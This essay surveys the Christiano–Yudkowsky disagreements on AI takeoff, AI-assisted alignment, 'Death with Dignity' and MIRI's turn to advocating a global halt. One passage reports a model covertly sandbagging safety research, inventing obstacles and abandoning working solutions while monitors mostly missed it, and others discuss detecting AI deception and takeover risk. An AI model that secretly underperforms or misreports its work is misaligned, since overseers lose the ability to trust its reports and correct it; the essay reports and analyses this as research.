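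Christiano and Yudkowsky ended up betting on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Under the terms in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI had to be built before the contest and keep to its time limits. Christiano put the probability at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem, usually problem 6, but Yudkowsky offered no number for that.

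The two men staked their credit as forecasters, measured in bits. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal a 16% probability and Christiano 8%, so Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit, if it happened. Otherwise, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. One bit is little evidence, and Christiano said he would have liked more bets.

Yudkowsky won in July 2025. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, described an experimental language model that took two 4.5-hour exams without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google also announced a gold medal. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

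Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both models solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. Neither model solved problem 6, which was much harder than anything AI had solved, so the event Christiano gave a 4% chance did not happen at this contest.

Before the result, Christiano had written that a gold medal might move his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, or somewhat less if the AI missed the hardest problem. But in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* he described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem-proving, so there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and a sudden advance there would be little evidence about progress in crowded areas. He was uneasy that he had ended up with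 the more contrarian forecast. The result shows that he underestimated AI at mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will take the world by surprise.

METR's November 2026 reports are more useful here. Time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold each year. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR used OpenAI's published figures to calculate that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code.

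The rise in time horizons seems to fit Christiano's view, because anybody can watch it happening and prepare for the next step. Nothing like the unannounced jump that Yudkowsky feared has occurred. The loss figures fit Christiano's view less well. They show a steeper slope rather than a single leap, but someone who had extrapolated the 2022–2025 trend would have been badly wrong within a year.

Neither report measures world output, which Christiano's definition depends on. Capabilities can rise tenfold in a year while factories, regulations and hiring change slowly, and in that case the economy might not complete a four-year doubling before much faster growth begins. Christiano seems to have become less confident in a slow takeoff as he defined it. In April 2026, a LessWrong commenter who had spoken to him a few days earlier reported that he now gave it only about a 40% chance. This second-hand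 account predates METR's November reports. Progress has been more continuous than Yudkowsky suggested, but it may leave less time than Christiano once expected.

### Can weaker AIs help align stronger ones?

Christiano replied to "AGI Ruin" in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, and accepted about half of the list. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He also agreed that dangerous systems might arrive soon without experts agreeing that they were dangerous, and that the world might respond uselessly even if experts did agree. He thought many alignment projects made no progress on the main difficulties. He expected AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world in years rather than decades, and possibly in only months.

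Like Shah, Christiano accepted that the first critical try has to succeed, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky that earlier experiments teach little. Researchers could build small examples of alignment failures and set standards for understanding models, even if they could not yet meet those standards. But nothing would force a company to meet them before it built AGI. Christiano thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

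He also expected that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it would be able to speed up alignment research greatly. It would propose ideas, find faults in them and suggest repairs. People could check the results, because checking a solution is easier than finding one in almost every field. Companies would train such systems on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine their abilities in large projects alongside people. He thought no single pivotal act would be needed. AI could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk, and taking opportunities that a misaligned AI might otherwise use to gain power.

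Yudkowsky had already rejected a version of this when he and Ngo discussed using AI for alignment research. He thought the work would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than designing nanomachines. An AI that people could trust with the job would already have to be aligned. Christiano answered that AI would start helping in small ways, long before anyone had to trust it with the whole problem, though he conceded that this did not eliminate the problem.

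Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated the items of "AGI Ruin", and Victoria Krakovna published their opinions in August 2022. They mostly disagreed that somebody must carry out a pivotal act (item 6), since they thought the dangerous period could end without one drastic move by a few people. They split over whether developers could cooperate to avoid building AGI (item 4), whether a weak AI could do enough to help (item 7) and whether alignment would have to survive a large distributional shift (item 10). They often accepted an item as written but disagreed about how much danger followed from it. Their answers show that people who worked on the problem full time could accept much of the technical case and still reject the strategic conclusion, though such a tiny sample, drawn from Shah's own employer, can't show what the field believed.

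Christiano's description of how companies would train AI has held up well. Developers now train models on very large numbers of short tasks, and people use those models as collaborators in programming and research. "AGI Ruin" contains few forecasts about systems this weak, so it is harder to grade. Yudkowsky defends this by arguing that one can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its route. That is sometimes true, but a forecaster who correctly predicts the intermediate steps gives people some reason to trust his prediction of the outcome.

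It is less clear whether the models can do the alignment research that matters. They can search transcripts for bad behaviour, catch other models cheating on tasks and run interpretability experiments. Companies can train these skills because they can often score the results. They have no comparable way to score a new idea for aligning a system more intelligent than its makers. In April 2026, LessWrong users disagreed over whether help with the easier work would eventually lead to help with the harder work.

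An AI may also be able to help but not do so. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when framed as capabilities research. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

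This is a serious problem for Christiano's argument that AI will speed up alignment along with everything else. If a model works harder on capabilities than on alignment, it will speed up capabilities more. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap, so a company that tested that model and trusted its successor would have been mistaken. But OpenAI found the problem in a model that was not capable enough for the mistake to be fatal, and other developers can now test for it. Christiano predicted this kind of learning from weaker systems, though OpenAI has not found the exact cause.

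*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* compares alignment to two engineering projects. If people can detect and evaluate the remaining problems, alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine, and the essay is optimistic that developers will manage it. But it may be as hard as the Apollo programme, and the essay argues that the evidence so far has done little to rule this out. GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research was detectable, but the monitors missed it and people had to notice it themselves.

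## "Death with Dignity" and MIRI's turn from technical research

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky discussed what people who expect alignment to fail should work on, in an online chat with invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous. MIRI published the log on 11 November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. One guest asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were their dictator. He said he didn't know. He saw no way out through hard work alone, so he thought people could only hope for a miracle and prepare for it without knowing what it would be. In practice, he said, this probably meant "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", the mainline being the course of events he expected.

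He did want a place to run sizeable machine learning projects with people he trusted, without ever publishing the results. He thought anyone trying to exploit a miracle would need one, because published work would let less careful groups catch up.

Yudkowsky blamed the grim outlook on technical difficulties. A guest objected that if a few cautious projects couldn't stop the next group from building AGI, that sounded like a failure of coordination. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't been considering a humanity with a "collective telepathic hivemind". At any level of cooperation he found remotely plausible, the cautious projects would still need an aligned AI to stop the next group. Asked about frightening the public, he questioned the point of a delay of three months or two years if everyone died at the end of it. He expected officials to treat the fear as a reason to build their own AGI first.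 MIRI later changed its mind about much of this.

### Measuring dignity

"Death with Dignity", which Yudkowsky posted the following April, expanded his remark about the mainline into an argument. He thought humanity's chance of survival was so low that doubling it would take it "from 0% to 0%", and people find it hard to stay motivated by such a change. He suggested that they instead try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he defined as an improvement in humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1−p) and the log odds, in bits, are log₂(p/(1−p)), so a project that doubles the odds adds one bit.

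Suppose a project raises humanity's probability of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%. The log odds go from about −9.96 to −8.96, a gain of one bit. Raising the probability from 50% to 67% also gains about one bit, since the log odds go from 0 to about 1. Bits from different projects add up, and ten bits would raise the probability from 0.1% to about 50%. Yudkowsky accepted this in principle but told readers not to get their hopes up. He expected a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, and further bad news to make things worse.

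Bits are a bad measure of how much good a project does. A rise from 50% to 67% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% are each worth about one bit, but the first adds about 170 times as much probability of survival. However, humanity has only one starting point, and projects that start from the same probability rank in the same order by either measure, so the new unit changes how the work feels without changing which work is best.

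Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, where the same effort changes the probability most. He had burned himself out to some degree and was now trying a little less hard. Most of the post is an imaginary question-and-answer session. When the questioner asks whether dignity means accepting death and no longer fighting, Yudkowsky answers "Don't be ridiculous", since that would not improve anybody's odds.

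The questioner then asks why people shouldn't act as if a clever but almost certainly doomed scheme will work, since everyone dies otherwise. Yudkowsky replies that people who reason this way don't stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of one in 100,000. If a miracle happens, he argues, it will happen in the real world, probably in a way nobody chose, and this person won't be in a position to use it.

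He was just as firmly against lying to keep people calm or to attract money. He argued that if good people lie, others have no reason to believe them when hope appears and everyone has to coordinate quickly. He also warned against desperate, unethical acts, using the example of robbing a bank to give money to the poor. The robber considers the money he hands out but overlooks the damage to trust and to the cause he claims to serve. Yudkowsky expected extreme plans to save the world to fail in the same way, and he saw no sense in giving up his ethics for a failure. He recognised that speaking so plainly might drive some readers to desperation, but said he had tried for a while not to panic people and that hadn't particularly worked either.

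Very little of this advice depends on believing that doom is nearly certain. A reader who puts the chance of survival at 50% has the same reasons not to lie, rob banks or plan for an imaginary world.

### What was a joke

In the last exchange of the post, the questioner asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!", then adds that readers must decide which mental world to live in by working out what is true. Many readers were unsure what to make of this. Rob Bensinger replied with a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed before he posted it. He wrote that the title and the last answer were jokes but the pessimism was sincere, though "0%" was loose language. He added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the danger, did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's estimate or his way of motivating himself, and would become more optimistic if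 things improved.

Bensinger also pointed out that the pessimism was old. According to a 2014 newspaper report, Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose to double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where he was impressed by how cooperative and well informed some of the key people seemed. It fell again when the politics got worse and he decided that these people understood the problem less well than he had thought.

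To show that opinion inside MIRI varied, Bensinger cited a survey he had run a year earlier. He had asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Five MIRI researchers answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. These are not probabilities of extinction, because a future in which people survive but lose most of what they could have achieved would also count. Three of the five gave at least a 30% chance of avoiding such an outcome. Five volunteers can't represent a whole research staff, but their answers disprove the rumour that everyone at MIRI put the chance of success below 5%.

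### Is dignity the right thing to aim for?

One of the first commenters said that helping humanity die with dignity felt like giving up. Jeffrey Ladish argued this at more length in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He noted that searching for "dying with dignity" online brings up terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives rather than fight to survive. His alternative came from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly thinks about which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and plays as if one of them will turn up. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a more motivating name.

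Several readers doubted the comparison with card games, because a card player can list the outs but nobody can list all the ways humanity might survive AGI. Someone who bets on the one way they can see may ruin others they haven't noticed. These readers also worried that the slogan would encourage rash plans, since it's much easier to do great damage than to solve the problem. Ladish thought this concern was legitimate but worried more about a shortage of plans. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their motivation.

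Another reader defended dignity as a practical test, since people may still be able to tell which of two plans is more dignified when both seem to leave the chance of survival at 0%. Bensinger thought that people differ and should use whichever framing works for them, and he didn't recommend "death with dignity" to everyone. That seems right, because the question was about motivation and nobody had any evidence beyond their own experience.

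Holden Karnofsky disputed Yudkowsky's odds. His 2023 post "Success without dignity" argued that humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the alignment field grew no larger and made no surprising discoveries. With some luck, fairly basic precautions might be enough, though he added that this was no reason to relax. Yudkowsky's usual reply, that surprises are more often bad than good, doesn't answer this argument, because Karnofsky was not counting on a surprise. He thought the problem might be easier than Yudkowsky believed, which returns to the technical dispute.

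### A field that was not trying

Yudkowsky and Soares thought that hardly anyone was working on the right problems. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky made exceptions for a few people, including Christiano, who was trying to come up with foundational ideas, and Chris Olah, who was studying the insides of neural networks. But he considered Christiano's foundational ideas all wrong and expected Olah to get "far too little done far too late". He described the rest of the field as "a vast desert" of mostly fake, pointless or predictable work.

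In the last seven items of "AGI Ruin", he explained how this had come about. He wrote that researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. The field can't distinguish real progress from apparent progress, so he thought another billion dollars would mostly produce noise (item 38). Offering geniuses from other subjects $5 million each wouldn't fix this, because most of them became famous in fields where results can be checked quickly (item 40). Normally, bright young optimists fail at a hard problem, become cynical, and warn the next generation. He thought nobody would survive a failed AGI project to do this, so he wanted researchers to become cynical in advance (item 37). He saw no plan without gaping holes (item 42), and wrote that in a world likely to survive, half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead (item 43).

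Yudkowsky treated the list itself as evidence. He wrote that he had noticed these dangers without anyone arguing him into it (item 39), and that nobody else had written such a document in the years before he published (item 41). Christiano disagreed in his reply to "AGI Ruin". He thought the list mostly collected points that people had already made, and that others were publishing more careful arguments about more important difficulties.

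The complaint about incentives is plausible, since scientists in many fields prefer problems they can finish. But if the field has no reliable way to recognise progress, Yudkowsky's judgement that it has made almost none is also hard to check.

In a post a month later, Soares asked whether particular proposals could keep an AI pointed at a chosen goal through the sharp left turn. He wrote most of the post as dialogues with imaginary versions of real researchers. He warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the researchers and had shown the drafts to only a few of them.

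One proposal, eliciting latent knowledge, was to train a second system to report what an AI knows, so that people would find out as soon as the AI considered deceiving them. Soares compared this to scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scientists learn to read the visual cortex very well, but their tools stop working when one species invents language and starts thinking about topology. If the second system became clever enough to keep up with the AI, people would have to keep it honest through a sharp left turn as well.

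Soares was kinder about John Wentworth's natural abstractions, the hypothesis that very different minds will settle on many of the same concepts because those concepts reflect real structure in the world. If the hypothesis were true and people understood natural abstractions well enough, they might be able to find an AI's concept of something and point the AI at it. Soares doubted the hypothesis but said that success would solve a big part of the alignment problem. He also praised the work of some MIRI researchers, though he expected that work to take a century at the pace of the last decade. His overall forecast was "death by problem not assailed".

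Soares's standard is clear, but anyone who doubts that the sharp left turn will happen earns little credit under it. He acknowledged this about one proposal, saying that its author might not believe the problem was real. For such a researcher, most of his verdicts restate the disagreement over whether the turn will happen.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, had protested when the chat came out in November 2021. He wrote that almost nobody outside MIRI's core thought it impossible to align systems built with current methods, and that Yudkowsky had never given a good argument that it was. He was tired of telling stressed newcomers that they didn't need to master decision theory. Bensinger replied that a low opinion of most work on current systems was different from contempt for experiments. MIRI was funding Stuart Armstrong's research and employed Evan Hubinger, and its critics admired the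 work of both. Ngo thought the argument confused the difficulty of the problem with the power of existing methods. He compared Yudkowsky to somebody trying to cure ageing while newcomers offer him treatments for cancer.

Shimi later apologised for his tone and for stating impressions as facts, but said the underlying issues still mattered a lot to him. Bensinger's examples show that MIRI valued some outside work, but they don't address the complaint that its leaders had dismissed most of the field in a few sentences. Another commenter suggested that MIRI's core staff at least spend an hour a month tackling specific problems and publish the results.

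### Had MIRI given up?

By February 2023 many people in the field believed that MIRI had given up, and its staff and former staff were arguing with them on LessWrong. Bensinger called the claim false because the agent foundations team and at least one team from the 2017 programme had never stopped working. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, saw no research agenda promising enough to work on themselves. One participant said that if asked whether they spent time every working day on a technical research agenda, both men would have said yes in 2020 and no in 2023. Bensinger objected that people were treating "we don't know what to do" as if it meant "we know what to do, but we don't want to do it".

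MIRI settled on a new direction later that year, and Malo Bourgon, by then its chief executive, described it in January 2024. MIRI's first priority would be an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Its second would be explaining the danger to a broad audience in support of that aim, and its third would be research. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Bourgon thought even this plan was very unlikely to save the world, but he knew of none with better odds.

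Lisa Thiergart, who worked on research at MIRI, recorded her dissent in a footnote. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and she wanted more experimental work and more technical work on safety standards that regulators could use. She also thought that trying to persuade scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within three years.

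Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, saw a different risk, that a few years of apparent progress on alignment, real or not, might destroy MIRI's credibility. Yudkowsky had written that civilisation as it stood could not align AI even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, partly because it couldn't tell real alignment research from bogus. Dai asked how policymakers would recognise that MIRI was right if that was so. Bensinger replied that MIRI should say what it believed and lose credibility if it turned out to be wrong.

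The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it. After the 2024 update, MIRI's communications team said that the organisation still did some alignment research, but much less than before. In the comments on MIRI's December fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025), MIRI employee Duncan Sabien wrote about the team in the past tense, calling it a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

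### What caused the turn

According to its 2024 end-of-year report, MIRI began to cut back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, before any of the pessimistic posts, and turned to communication and governance in 2023. People who read "Death with Dignity" as the announcement of a new strategy therefore had the order of events wrong. The failure of MIRI's own programme explains the cutback, and the 2022 posts followed from it, though they were mainly for people who might do technical work.

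The reaction of a much wider audience in 2023 explains the second. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless* in February and published an article in *TIME* in March that called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. MIRI reported that the article was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week, and that the public and policymakers responded more reasonably than it had expected. Prominent AI scientists and the heads of the leading companies also said publicly that AI might cause extinction. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking guests for their probability of doom. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, which lowered their hopes of a technical solution in time.

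The 2022 posts recorded MIRI's pessimism more than they changed its direction. They may have helped some readers take the later message seriously, but MIRI, in its own account, gives much more weight to the events of 2023.

### Calling for a halt

MIRI's call for a halt is consistent with item 4 of "AGI Ruin". Item 4 holds that restraint by the leading developers only delays the danger, but it makes an exception for a complete stop to hardware and software progress across the whole Earth. An enforced worldwide agreement is an attempt to get something close to that. Yudkowsky and Soares had changed their minds about whether anyone could achieve it. In July 2022 Soares agreed that good enough global coordination would win, but said that it "can't be done", though he supported people who tried to prove him wrong. He suggested that they practise on pandemics first.

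Soares and Yudkowsky made the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September 2025. Clara Collier, reviewing it in *Asterisk Magazine*, complained that Yudkowsky's conclusions had not changed since 2008, when he expected hand-written programs rather than neural networks. She thought modern systems might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Sabien answered in the comments on MIRI's appeal that the argument had never depended on how people would build AI, and that systems nobody designed in detail give even less reason for confidence. His reply explains why the conclusion could stay the same, but it also makes it harder to say what discovery about neural networks would count against it.

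MIRI aimed to raise $6 million in the appeal, its first in six years. It reported raising just over $1.8 million and securing all the available matching funds. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 but expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves even without new donations, which was more than its middle estimate of $8 million for the 2026 budget.

MIRI now has a technical governance team, which works out how a halt could operate. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the team's proposed treaty starts from the premise that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) proposed legal bans on research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, backed by several kinds of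 verification. They believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also wrote that the political will did not yet exist.

Most of MIRI's other work in 2026 tries to create that will. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), a June update, lists interviews with Soares, a television appearance by Bourgon and six new papers by the governance team. In October, MIRI updated a memo that collects Chinese government statements on AI governance to show that China has long signalled a willingness to cooperate. Another recent post, "Meeting the moment", says the global conversation on AI has begun, and cites AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees who have called for a possible slowdown. In 2021, Yudkowsky had doubted that public alarm would help.
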